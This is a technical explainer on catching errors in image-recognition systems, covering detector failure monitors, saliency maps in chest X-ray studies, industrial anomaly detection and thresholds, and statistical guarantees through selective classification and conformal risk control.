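An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. If it misses an object, such as a scratch on a metal part or a nodule in a lung, there is no box and therefore no score to check.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor for a detector that looks for people in photographs. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor measures the angle between the lists. They trained the monitor to produce a small angle if the detector had found everyone in the image and a large angle if it had missed someone.

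On 2,693 test photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. The researchers set the monitor's threshold to raise false alarms on 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector had found 84.5% of the people. The monitor's AUROC for identifying images with a missed person was 0.929. Three methods that measure unfamiliarity scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than chance, because the detector often misses people in ordinary scenes.

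The comparison partly reflects a difference in training, since only the monitor had learned from examples of missed people. A simpler classifier trained on the same labels but with DINO's features alone raised the share found only from 64.3% to 69.1%, so using both sets of features was important. The angle mattered less, because an ordinary classification layer in its place reached 83.7%.

The monitor was much less useful on unfamiliar images, such as cartoons, sketches and photographs taken in bad weather. With the threshold unchanged, keeping only the images the monitor accepted raised the average share of people the detector found from 29.1% to just 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and new types of image, which its results contradict. The monitor also had many errors to learn from because the detector misses so many people. An inspection system that misses one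 defect in a hundred would provide far fewer examples.

### Checking the reasons for a prediction

A system can also check whether the attributes a classifier detects in an image seem to support its answer. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) does this with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. For each class, the paper lists visible attributes, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. If the attributes that best match the image all belong to the predicted class, confidence is high. If they belong to several classes, confidence is low, and a person can see which attributes conflict.

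On ImageNet, the method had a failure AUROC of 0.809 with one version of CLIP. Softmax confidence reached 0.794 when based on class names alone and 0.808 when based on the average match with each class's attributes, so ranking the attributes added almost nothing. The tests covered everyday and satellite photographs, not medical scans or industrial parts.

Saliency maps are more common in medical imaging. A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. Many products show one beside each result, on the assumption that a doctor will notice if the network relied on the wrong area. If this works, software might be able to automate the check.

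### The three-site chest X-ray study

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested that idea on two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. They trained both on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked every radiograph for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

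For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the map's heat inside the chest by the share of the image the chest covered. If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the result is 1.5. Evenly spread heat gives 1. They measured confidence by how far the network's output was from the cut-off for reporting a finding.

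The maps were often inaccurate. Radiologists at Stanford outlined findings, and the maps' hottest point fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% of the time for ViT-B/16. When other radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and site. The table shows the failure AUROC for findings reported by DenseNet-121.

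| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Concentration of the map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding the map to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Chapagai and colleagues fitted the combined detector on NIH patients and then used it unchanged at the other sites. Adding the explanation map never raised the failure AUROC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. This held for both networks at every site, and for both missed findings and false alarms.

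At the Hanoi hospitals, the map made the DenseNet-121 detector worse because the relation between map concentration and correctness had reversed. At the NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to lower their scores. In Hanoi, such predictions were more likely to be right. LIME and SHAP, two other methods of drawing the maps, showed the same reversal, so it was not specific to one method. Much of it probably came from the different mix of findings at the two sites, since the map was nearly useless at both when each finding was considered separately.

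Refitting the detector with labelled radiographs from Hanoi corrected the sign but still did not reliably improve results for false alarms. Confidence remained the better way to screen them out. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the reported findings lowered the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting findings by map was slightly worse than keeping them all.

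For DenseNet-121, the saliency map adds little partly because it is computed from the same values as the logit. The network gives each location in the image a value for the finding, and the logit is the average of these values plus a constant. The map shows the positive values. If one image has values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 in four locations and another has 2 in all four, both averages are 2, so the logits are equal even though the maps differ. The map shows where the evidence lies, but it does not provide an independent check on the prediction.

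The evidence for most false alarms lay inside the chest, as it did for correct findings, rather than in, for example, text in the corner of the image. Its location therefore did little to distinguish false alarms from correct findings, so a plausible heat map is weak grounds for trusting a prediction.

The maps were slightly more useful for detecting missed findings after refitting with local labels. The failure AUROC rose by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The researchers added this analysis after their planned tests, and the gains depended on weights specific to each hospital.

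Software extracted the study's NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent false alarms may have been real findings. The researchers tested only how strongly the maps concentrated on the chest, and another measurement might work better. They did not test whether radiologists could spot errors by looking at the maps.

The fixed cut-off for reporting a finding was a much larger problem at the new hospitals. It caused DenseNet-121's sensitivity to oedema to fall from 0.424 to 0.008 at Stanford. ViT-B/16 found no cases of oedema there, and DenseNet-121's sensitivity to an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals use their labelled cases to adjust cut-offs and confidence scores rather than to build a check based on saliency maps.

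## How are missed defects caught when defects are too rare to learn from?

Factories find defects by measuring how far an image is from the training images, although this distance is a poor guide to a classifier's errors. A classifier needs training examples of every class. If 0.1% of parts are defective, a factory has to make about 10,000 parts to get ten defects, and someone has to find and label them. Ten examples are also unlikely to cover every kind of defect. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) describes VAD, a set of production images in which a single product has more than 20 kinds of defect.

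Industrial anomaly detection needs no examples of defects because it learns only from images of good parts. The software divides the image of each new part into small regions and measures how far each one is from its closest match in the good images. The largest distance becomes the part's anomaly score. Parts that score below a threshold pass, and the factory rejects the rest or sends them to an inspector.

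The anomaly score is an inverted confidence score, since a very low value means a very confident pass. A defect that barely raises the score is therefore an undetected error.

### PatchCore and its stored examples

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which remains a standard baseline. It relies on a network already trained on ImageNet and needs no further training. It works in four steps:

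1. Run the good images through the network and take the features from its middle layers. The last layers are too specialised in telling ImageNet's classes apart.
2. Average the features of each small region, or patch, with those of its neighbours, so that a slight shift in the part's position matters less. Store the results in a memory bank.
3. Thin out the bank, keeping a subset that still covers the full range of normal features.
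4. For a new part, measure the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The largest distance, with a small adjustment, is the anomaly score.

In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a set of 200 to 300 good images typically yields about 200,000 stored patches before thinning. Each new image has 784 patches to compare with them. The paper's version of the method averages the distances to the nine nearest stored patches.

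Taking the largest distance matters because most defects are small. Suppose a scratch gives one patch a distance of 9, while the other 783 patches have a distance of 1. The average is 1.01. A sound part with a slightly coarse surface might have a distance of 1.5 everywhere, so it would have a higher average than the scratched part and be ranked as more suspicious. Using the maximum ranks them correctly, because the scratched part scores 9 and the sound part scores 1.5.

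The drawback is that any one of the 784 patches can cause a good part to be flagged as defective. If each patch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, about 7.5% of good parts would be flagged. A factory that raises the threshold to stop these false alarms will pass more faint defects.

### EfficientAD and its student network

Searching a large memory bank takes time, and some production lines need an answer within milliseconds. *EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2023) replaces the bank with two small networks. The "teacher" converts each patch of 33 × 33 pixels into a list of features. The "student" has nearly the same design and learns to produce the same features, but trains only on good parts. On an unfamiliar region, the two outputs usually differ, and the average squared difference is the region's anomaly score.

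Suppose the teacher's output for a patch of smooth metal is (2, 5) and the student's is (2.1, 4.9). The average squared difference is 0.01. For a cracked patch, the teacher's output might be (7, 1) and the student's (3, 4), which gives 12.5.

The method detects defects by the difference between the student's output and the teacher's, so it fails if the student also learns to match the teacher on defects. Batzner and colleagues observed that training on more images can have this effect. They therefore trained the student mainly on the patches where its output differed most from the teacher's. They also penalised it for producing any output on unrelated ImageNet photographs, to discourage it from matching the teacher on anything other than good parts.

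A small patch can't show that a part has one cable too many. EfficientAD therefore includes a third network, an autoencoder, which compresses the whole image into 64 numbers and rebuilds the teacher's features from them. If every training image had one cable between two connectors, the autoencoder will usually rebuild the features of an image with two cables badly. Autoencoders also blur fine detail on good parts, which could cause false alarms. The student therefore also learns to predict the autoencoder's output, including its usual blur, and the system scores only the difference between that prediction and the actual output. EfficientAD takes about 2 milliseconds per image.

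### Defects with low anomaly scores

Small defects are the most likely to be missed. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, retested a 2025 method that summarises each part's normal appearance from the part's own image and flags whatever it can't reconstruct from that summary. On MVTec AD, the standard benchmark of 15 products and materials, a randomly chosen defective part had a 99.7% chance of getting a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one (the detection AUROC).

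They then set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of the good test images. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, 91 scored below it. The researchers had expected large defects to be harder to detect, because a large defect leaves less normal surface to summarise. They pooled the images of all the products, so differences between products may explain part of the result.

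Many newer systems use vision transformers, which process an image in square blocks called tokens. According to *NFAD* (2026), defects smaller than one token remain hard to outline because the token that responds to the defect contains mostly normal pixels. Size isn't the only factor, since the detector in *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) found very small defects in rice and walnuts but often missed thin scratches on cans and sheet metal, or a single hair in fruit jelly.

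Missing components pose a different problem, because every patch of the image can look normal. MVTec, a machine-vision company that publishes several of these benchmarks, calls these logical anomalies, in contrast to structural ones such as scratches and dents. PatchCore compares each patch with stored patches from anywhere on the part, so if a screw is missing, the bare plastic underneath may closely match bare plastic elsewhere. SuperADD, which uses a similar bank of stored patches, often failed to flag wall plugs with pieces broken off or an empty vial.

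Lighting can hide a defect or make a defect-free surface look strange. When Liang and Osorio Rivera tested their detector, its detection AUROC fell by 4.0 percentage points on underexposed images but changed little on overexposed ones. These differences are rough because each product had only 4 to 12 good images per lighting condition.

Some defects never reach the detector. In the original PatchCore tests, the software shrank each image to 256 pixels across and kept only the central 224, which discarded 23% of the area. A crack in the discarded margin can't raise the anomaly score. Baitieva and colleagues call the assumption behind such cropping "potentially dangerous" and turned cropping off in their own tests. Defects on the underside of a part are also missed if no camera photographs it.

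### Setting a threshold without defects

A factory can use images of good parts to work out how many good parts a threshold will reject, but not how many defects it will pass. Suppose the scores of good parts follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the factory rejects parts that score above 14. It will reject 2.3% of good parts. If wide scratches score 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, only 2.3% of them will pass. If hairline cracks score 15 on average, with the same standard deviation, 37% will pass.

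To catch 98% of the hairline cracks, the factory would have to lower the threshold to about 8.8 and reject 72% of its good parts, but it wouldn't know this if it had never seen a hairline crack.

Detection AUROC hides the problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. For the hairline cracks, it is 0.92, which sounds good for a detector that passes more than a third of them. It also stays the same if a change in lighting moves every score by the same amount:

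| Change in all scores | Good parts rejected | Hairline cracks passed | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Up by 3 | 31% | 9% | 0.92 |
| Down by 3 | 0.02% | 75% | 0.92 |

The last row is the most dangerous, because false alarms nearly disappear and the line seems to be running well.

Researchers often avoid the problem of rare defects by choosing the threshold using the labelled defects in the test set. Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi (2026), in *The Threshold Paradox*, measured how much this overstates performance. When they set thresholds using only 10% of the defects in MVTec AD and tested on all of them, the system missed 30 of 92 defects in leather and 58 of 119 in screws.

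Leaving out whole kinds of defect when setting the threshold could be worse. When the researchers left out contaminated bottles, the threshold for bottles missed five defects. When they left out two kinds of surface damage on tiles, the threshold for tiles missed 28 of 30 defects, while one set with every kind missed none. This is probably because there is a wide gap between the scores of good parts and known defects. If good parts score below 12 and known defects above 30, any threshold in between separates them perfectly, but a threshold of 25 will pass a new kind of defect that scores 20.

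The labels can also be wrong. Cools and colleagues found MVTec AD images labelled "good" that show a loose thread in a carpet, a cracked hazelnut and misaligned zip teeth. A system whose threshold is tuned to match those labels may miss similar defects.

The alternative is to set the threshold using only good parts that the detector hasn't learned from. PatchCore's training images make up its memory bank, so their distances from the bank are artificially small. A threshold based on them is too low and rejects many new good parts. Cools and colleagues held back a quarter of the good images, smoothed the distribution of their scores, and set the threshold at the 97.5th percentile.

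With this rule, their own detector missed about 2% of the defects in MVTec AD. Its reported accuracy implies that it also rejected roughly one in eight good images, well above the 2.5% the percentile suggests. Dinomaly, an existing detector with nearly perfect results under the usual procedure, caught practically every defect with the same rule but rejected about three quarters of the good images.

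### Results on MVTec AD 2

By 2025, the leading methods differed by less than a percentage point on the older benchmarks. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder one in March of that year, with more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting. The INP-Former method, which had a detection AUROC of 99.7% on the old benchmark, reached only 63.4% on the new one in Liang and Osorio Rivera's test. It scored 52% on cans and 46% on wall plugs, both close to chance.

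MVTec keeps the answers for part of the test images secret, so developers can't tune their thresholds on them directly. The main ranking uses a pixel-level F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the system flags. Calculating this score requires choosing a threshold, a step that Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues say is often neglected in research (*From Benchmarks to Reality*, 2025). The table combines results from their 2025 competition with SuperADD's from May 2026.

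| Method | F1, lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL, the best 2025 entry | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The newer systems are much more robust to changes in lighting. These changes lowered EfficientAD's score by 48%, compared with about 5% for SuperADD. Roming and colleagues randomly brightened or darkened the training images by up to 20%, so their memory bank already contains some of this variation.

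PatchCore's very low score is probably due largely to its threshold. On AU-PRO, which rates how well the flagged regions cover the defects across many thresholds, PatchCore and EfficientAD scored almost the same on the same hidden images, at 41.9% and 40.0% with larger input images. When each used a single threshold, EfficientAD's score was four times as high as PatchCore's.

SuperADD sets its threshold without using any defective images. It holds back one eighth of the good images, takes the 95th percentile of their regional scores and multiplies it by a constant. Roming and colleagues report that constants between 1.3 and 1.5 worked well in their experiments, so test results probably had some influence on the choice. The threshold still missed part of a scratch on one metal sheet, although the scratch was visible in the anomaly map. On cans, the F1 score was only 11.6% in familiar lighting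 and 0.4% in mixed lighting.

A factory may only need to know whether to pass or reject a part, which is easier than outlining the defect. *RoBiS* (2025), another competition entry, had an F1 score of 51.0% for pixels but about 80% for whole images. The whole-image score is hard to interpret because many of the test images are defective, between 56% and 79% of the public ones in each lighting condition. If two thirds of the hidden images are defective too, a system that rejected every part would also score 80%.

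### Images from production lines

Most benchmarks contain defects that someone made in a laboratory. Baitieva and colleagues, who work at the car-parts manufacturer Valeo and at Intel, tested detectors on images from actual production as well. They also reported a measure closer to what a factory needs. It puts the threshold where 2% of defective parts pass and counts the share of good parts that also pass. These are the results for four detectors on VAD:

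| Method | Detection AUROC | Good parts passed when 2% of defects pass |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.0% | 16.5% |
| MSFlow | 84.4% | 26.6% |
| GLASS | 79.2% | 10.3% |
| DRAEM | 57.7% | 1.8% |

PatchCore had the best AUROC, but MSFlow would save inspectors more work. In the earlier example of a factory that makes 1,000,000 parts, 1,000 of them defective, PatchCore at this threshold would pass 20 defects and about 165,000 good parts. Inspectors would check the other 835,000. With the costs assumed in that example, the total cost is about 855,000 units, 14% less than reviewing everything, whereas the invented system saved 98%.

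Other products are easier. On images of pills from a pharmaceutical line, PatchCore passed 45.0% of the good ones and GLASS passed 54.7%. On BTAD, a set of three industrial products, the best method passed 71.5%, so more than a quarter of the good parts would still need a review.

The results come from stored images, not from counting defective parts that left a running line. They overstate performance in one respect, because finding the 2% point requires the scores of known defects, and a new line has no known defects. They may also understate performance, because the researchers shrank all images to 256 × 256 pixels, which can erase fine defects.

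Labelled defects don't remove the problem either. The weld classifier described at the beginning had trained on them and still had nine escapes.

### Synthetic defects

Developers can also create artificial defects to train on. DRAEM uses a collection of textures to add defects to images of good parts, then trains a network to find them. GLASS also creates artificial defects by altering features inside the network. Results depend heavily on the product. GLASS was the best of eight methods on pills, but both GLASS and DRAEM did badly on the VAD dataset, where DRAEM was not much better than chance. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that DRAEM's texture-based defects may be inadequate for detecting complex real ones.

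Image generators can make more realistic defects if they start from a few real ones. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues tried this in August 2026 on the printed casings of Philips electric shavers. They trained a generator on 50 real images of three defects (fingerprints, smudges and interrupted print) and produced 500 synthetic images of each defect.

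One inspection system first cuts the casing out of the image and checks the print. EfficientAD, trained on 50 good casings, then scores each casing for anomalies. Casings with a low score pass as defect-free, and a classifier sorts the rest by type of defect. If the classifier is uncertain, a person takes over.

The researchers compared two classifiers: an ensemble of five networks and a Bayesian network, which varies some of its weights at random from one pass to the next. They trained both on 10 to 15 real images per class, plus synthetic ones, and tested them on 24 real images, eight of each defect.

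| Training images per class | Ensemble, correct of 24 | Bayesian network, correct of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 16 |
| 100 | 18 | 18 |
| 500 | 18 | 20 |

The best result is 20 of 24 images correct (83.3%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 95%. The two methods' results never differ by more than two images, so the test can't establish which is better. More synthetic images seem to help, but even the smallest training set was at least 70% synthetic, and the table has no result for real images alone.

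The averages may also hide a complete failure on one defect. With 50 images per class, the Bayesian network had an accuracy of 0.667, an average precision of 0.500 and an F1 score of 0.556. A classifier would get these scores if it recognised every example of two defects and gave all eight examples of the third the same wrong label.

#### What the uncertainty check can catch

On an easier task with only fingerprints and smudges, both classifiers got all 16 test images right. The Bayesian network's reported model uncertainty was 0.00 with every training set, while the ensemble's was above zero on the same images. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues attribute the zeros to how the Bayesian method estimates uncertainty, not to a real absence of it.

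On the three-defect task, the most accurate Bayesian network had an average uncertainty of only 0.0016, although it was wrong on four of 24 images. The ensemble's average uncertainty was 0.0275. The study reports no failure AUROC or selective risk, so it's unclear whether the wrong answers had higher uncertainty than the right ones. The test also contained no unfamiliar defects, which the uncertainty check is supposed to send to a person.

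The order of the stages creates a larger gap, because a casing that passes the anomaly stage never reaches the classifier, so the uncertainty check can't catch it. If EfficientAD passed 50 of 1,000 defective casings, all 50 would be missed even if the classifier were perfect. The researchers have not yet tested the stages together, so the share of defective casings that EfficientAD would pass is unknown.

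A factory could close part of this gap by running the classifier on every casing. The ensemble takes 0.06 seconds per image, compared with 0.25 for the anomaly stage. But the classifier would need a class for good casings, because it currently has only defect classes. A good casing that EfficientAD flags by mistake may therefore get a confident defect label.

The steel classifier built by Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya has no class for sound steel either. It made two errors, labelling a scratch as an inclusion (foreign material in the steel) and an inclusion as a pitted surface. Its review rule sent both to an inspector, but neither was an escape in the usual sense. When the system "accepts" a sheet, it has classified the defect as a scratch, which the researchers count as minor. The test therefore can't show how often the system would pass defective steel as sound.

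The review rule was also much stricter than necessary for those images. Both errors had a confidence below 0.60, so lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 would have accepted 256 of the 270 images instead of 33, still without an error. But nobody could have known that without the test answers, and a threshold chosen from two errors could easily fail on the next batch of steel.

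## Can the rate of undetected errors be guaranteed?

A threshold that lets no errors through in a small test may still let some through in the next batch of parts. A factory or hospital may therefore want a guarantee, meaning an upper limit on the selective risk or the miss rate that holds with a stated probability. Statistical methods can provide one for any classifier, but they need many labelled cases that resemble those the system will process in use.

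### How many error-free cases are enough?

If the true selective risk is p, the chance that n randomly chosen accepted cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is about 3/n. Every error in the sample raises the bound:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed to show fewer than 10 per million |
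|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 | 630,000 |

Someone has to find the right answer for each of these cases. At the £350 per radiograph assumed in the weld study, 3,000 manual readings would cost about £1 million.

The steel classifier built by Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya was right on all 33 images it accepted. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is 8.7%, close to the 9.1% given by the approximation 3/n. Their published interval for accuracy, 89.4% to 100%, allows an error rate of up to 10.6%. This limit is higher because a two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of missing the true value at each end, while a one-sided bound leaves 5% at one end. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 accepted images without an error. The system accepted only 12% of its images, so the test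 set would need about 2,450 images instead of 270.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed selective risk

These bounds are valid only if the developers fixed the threshold before looking at the answers. Usually they try several and keep the best. Suppose 20 thresholds are all unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one threshold would pass 64% of the time. Tests on the same images are not independent, but the risk that an unsafe threshold passes still grows with the number tried.

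The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each is tested at 0.25%, so showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,000 error-free cases instead of 3,000.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a procedure for choosing a threshold:

1. Choose a target selective risk and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee is wrong.
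2. Sort labelled images held back from training by confidence.
3. Try a threshold in the middle of the list. Count the accepted images, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Calculate the upper bound b on the error rate. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, try a higher one.

Each trial halves the remaining range, so 5,000 images require only 13 thresholds. The bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ/13:

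Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / 13, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of them wrong. However, the guarantee looks overstated. They report an upper bound of 0.99% at 99.9% confidence, but their figures imply about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted images, for which the formula gives about 1.5%.

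*ShiftGuard* applied the same kind of bound to CIFAR-10 in 2026. It compared five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each score, and three sizes of calibration set (the labelled images used to choose the threshold). The 5% allowed chance that a limit is wrong was therefore divided among 315 combinations, leaving 0.016% for each. With 1,000 calibration images and entropy as the score, the chosen threshold accepted 846 images, of which 15 were wrong. The observed error rate was 1.8%, but the guaranteed limit was 4.03%. If the developers had fixed this one threshold in advance, the limit would have been about 2.7%. On 10,000 new images, the selective risk was 2.05%.

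The table shows the coverage that two of the scores achieved with a guaranteed selective risk of at most 5%.

| Calibration images | Entropy | Softmax confidence, entropy and feature distance combined |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | No threshold qualified |
| 500 | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% |

With so many combinations, a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images without an error to qualify, compared with 59 if it is the only one tested. With only 250 images, one or two confident errors can rule out every threshold. A poor ranking therefore reduces coverage more when labels are scarce.

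*Learn then Test* (2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test, and uses the exact binomial calculation for selective classification.

### Conformal prediction with nine welds

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and the set contains the right label with a chosen probability. Suppose a classifier sorts welds into "sound" and "cracked", and inspectors have labelled nine welds for calibration.

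1. For each of the nine welds, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1. The result is high when the correct label seemed unlikely. Suppose the nine results are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80.
2. Do the same for each possible label of a new weld. If the classifier gives "sound" a probability of 0.93 and "cracked" 0.07, the results are 0.07 and 0.93.
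3. For each label, count the calibration results that are at least as high, add 1 for the new weld and divide by 10. This is the label's p-value. Six results are at least 0.07, so "sound" gets 0.7. None reaches 0.93, so "cracked" gets 0.1.
4. Keep every label with a p-value above the chosen error rate ε. If ε is 0.2, only "sound" remains.

If the new weld comes from the same source as the other nine, the result for its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set leaves out the true label only if that result is one of the two highest, which happens 20% of the time. The set therefore contains the true label at least 80% of the time, even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier produces more sets that contain both labels.

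*Classification with Reject Option* combines this with deferral. The system accepts a prediction if the set contains exactly one label. A weld with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has both labels in its set, so it goes to an inspector. The system also defers a weld whose set is empty, which may mean that the weld resembles neither class.

The error rate among accepted cases is not ε but

selective risk = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

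Suppose ε is 5%, 60% of sets contain one label, and 40% contain both. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all the errors fall among the accepted cases, and the selective risk is 5/60, or 8.3%. A hospital that read "95% guaranteed" as a 5% error rate among accepted results would expect too few errors.

To apply the formula to new cases, a user counts the empty and single-label sets, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. But the estimate is valid only if the new cases resemble the calibration cases.

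The limit ε is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a higher error rate. To be at least 1 − δ sure of staying within ε, *Classification with Reject Option* runs the method at a stricter level:

ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h))

Here h is the number of calibration cases. For 95% certainty that no more than 5% of prediction sets leave out the correct label, a system with 1,000 calibration cases has to be set to a target error rate of 1.1%. With fewer than about 600 cases, the formula cannot give this assurance.

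### Limits on missed regions

For outlines, conformal risk control limits the average size of an error, such as the share of a tumour the outline misses. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to replace the usual threshold of 0.5, which gives no guarantee about missed tissue. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2025) applies it to lung cancer screening.

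Segmentation software marks every voxel whose tumour probability is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add voxels, so the missed share of the tumour falls or stays the same, while the outline may take in more healthy tissue. Developers choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(sum of the missed shares in n calibration scans + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next scan's tumour is missed completely. With 49 calibration scans and a limit of 20%, the missed shares can total at most 9, an average of 18.4% per scan. The method then guarantees an average missed share of at most 20% on new scans from the same source.

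Selective risk needs a different proof because it can rise when the threshold rises. If a stricter threshold removes one correct prediction and no errors, the error rate among the remaining cases goes up. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such risks, with a guarantee that depends on how much the chosen threshold shifts when the calibration data change. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses two thresholds, one to decide which cases to accept and another to set how many labels an accepted case may keep.

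A threshold can't recover a lesion to which the network gave almost no probability. For example, *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) cites a PET/CT study whose method could limit the share of tumour voxels missed, but not the chance of missing a whole lesion.

### A guarantee on misses needs real defects

Suppose a factory has 50 defective parts for calibration and the system catches them all. Conformal risk control then limits the miss rate to (0 + 1)/51, or about 2%. No threshold can guarantee a lower limit from these parts, except a trivial one, such as one that sends every part to an inspector. The 2% limit holds only on average, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 5.8%.

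The table shows how many defects a system has to catch, without missing any, to support each limit.

| Limit on the miss rate | Defects for an average guarantee | Defects for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

If 0.1% of parts are defective, a miss rate of 1% means 10 escapes per million parts. Finding 299 defects would take about 299,000 parts, and checking accepted parts directly would take roughly as many to show the same thing. Testing on defects saves effort only if the factory already has a stock of them, for example from customer returns. Synthetic defects are easier to get, but the guarantee then covers only defects like them.

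A guarantee for each kind of defect requires that each kind have its own examples. If only five of the 50 defective parts have hairline cracks, the lowest possible limit for hairline cracks is 1/6, or about 17%.

### What an average can hide

A limit on the average miss rate still allows high miss rates on individual images. Luo and Zhou (2025) note in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* that conformal risk control often leaves some images with very high miss rates and others with rates near zero.

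*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) tests conformal risk control on software that outlines 12 abdominal organs. With 25 calibration scans and a limit of 10% missed tissue, the method kept the average below 7% for every organ with a usable threshold. But for one organ, 17.4% of individual scans exceeded the limit, and the software missed about 92% or more of one organ in the worst 1% of scans. The paper also tests a stricter method, which must keep the average within the limit for at least 90% of possible calibration sets. With the same 25 calibration scans, at most 1% of individual scans exceeded the limit, although this method doesn't guarantee individual results either.

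A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for a particular group of cases. Shahid's *When Calibration Fails the Vulnerable Hospital* (June 2026) tested a single threshold on brain tumour scans from 1,251 patients at 20 institutions. Missed tissue stayed within the limit on average across the institutions but exceeded it at 40% of them, by 7.8 percentage points at the worst one.

#### Separate limits for separate groups

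In November 2026, Paul and colleagues found the same problem within single images. Their software leaves a finished outline unchanged and marks the pixels most likely to be wrong for a reviewer to check. They set a limit of 20% on the average share of wrong pixels left unmarked.

Most wrong pixels lie close to the outline, where a small disagreement about its position creates a thin band of errors. The software could therefore meet the limit mainly by marking pixels near the outline, where a reviewer would look anyway. The errors it left unmarked included missed parts of lesions and false detections far from the outline.

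The researchers then divided each image into two regions, a band within five pixels of the outline and everything else, and calibrated a separate threshold for each region. The table shows results on 325 magnified skin photographs and 98 breast ultrasound images.

| | Skin | Breast |
|---|---|---|
| Distant errors left unmarked, one threshold | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Distant errors left unmarked, two thresholds | 19.3% | 20.9% |
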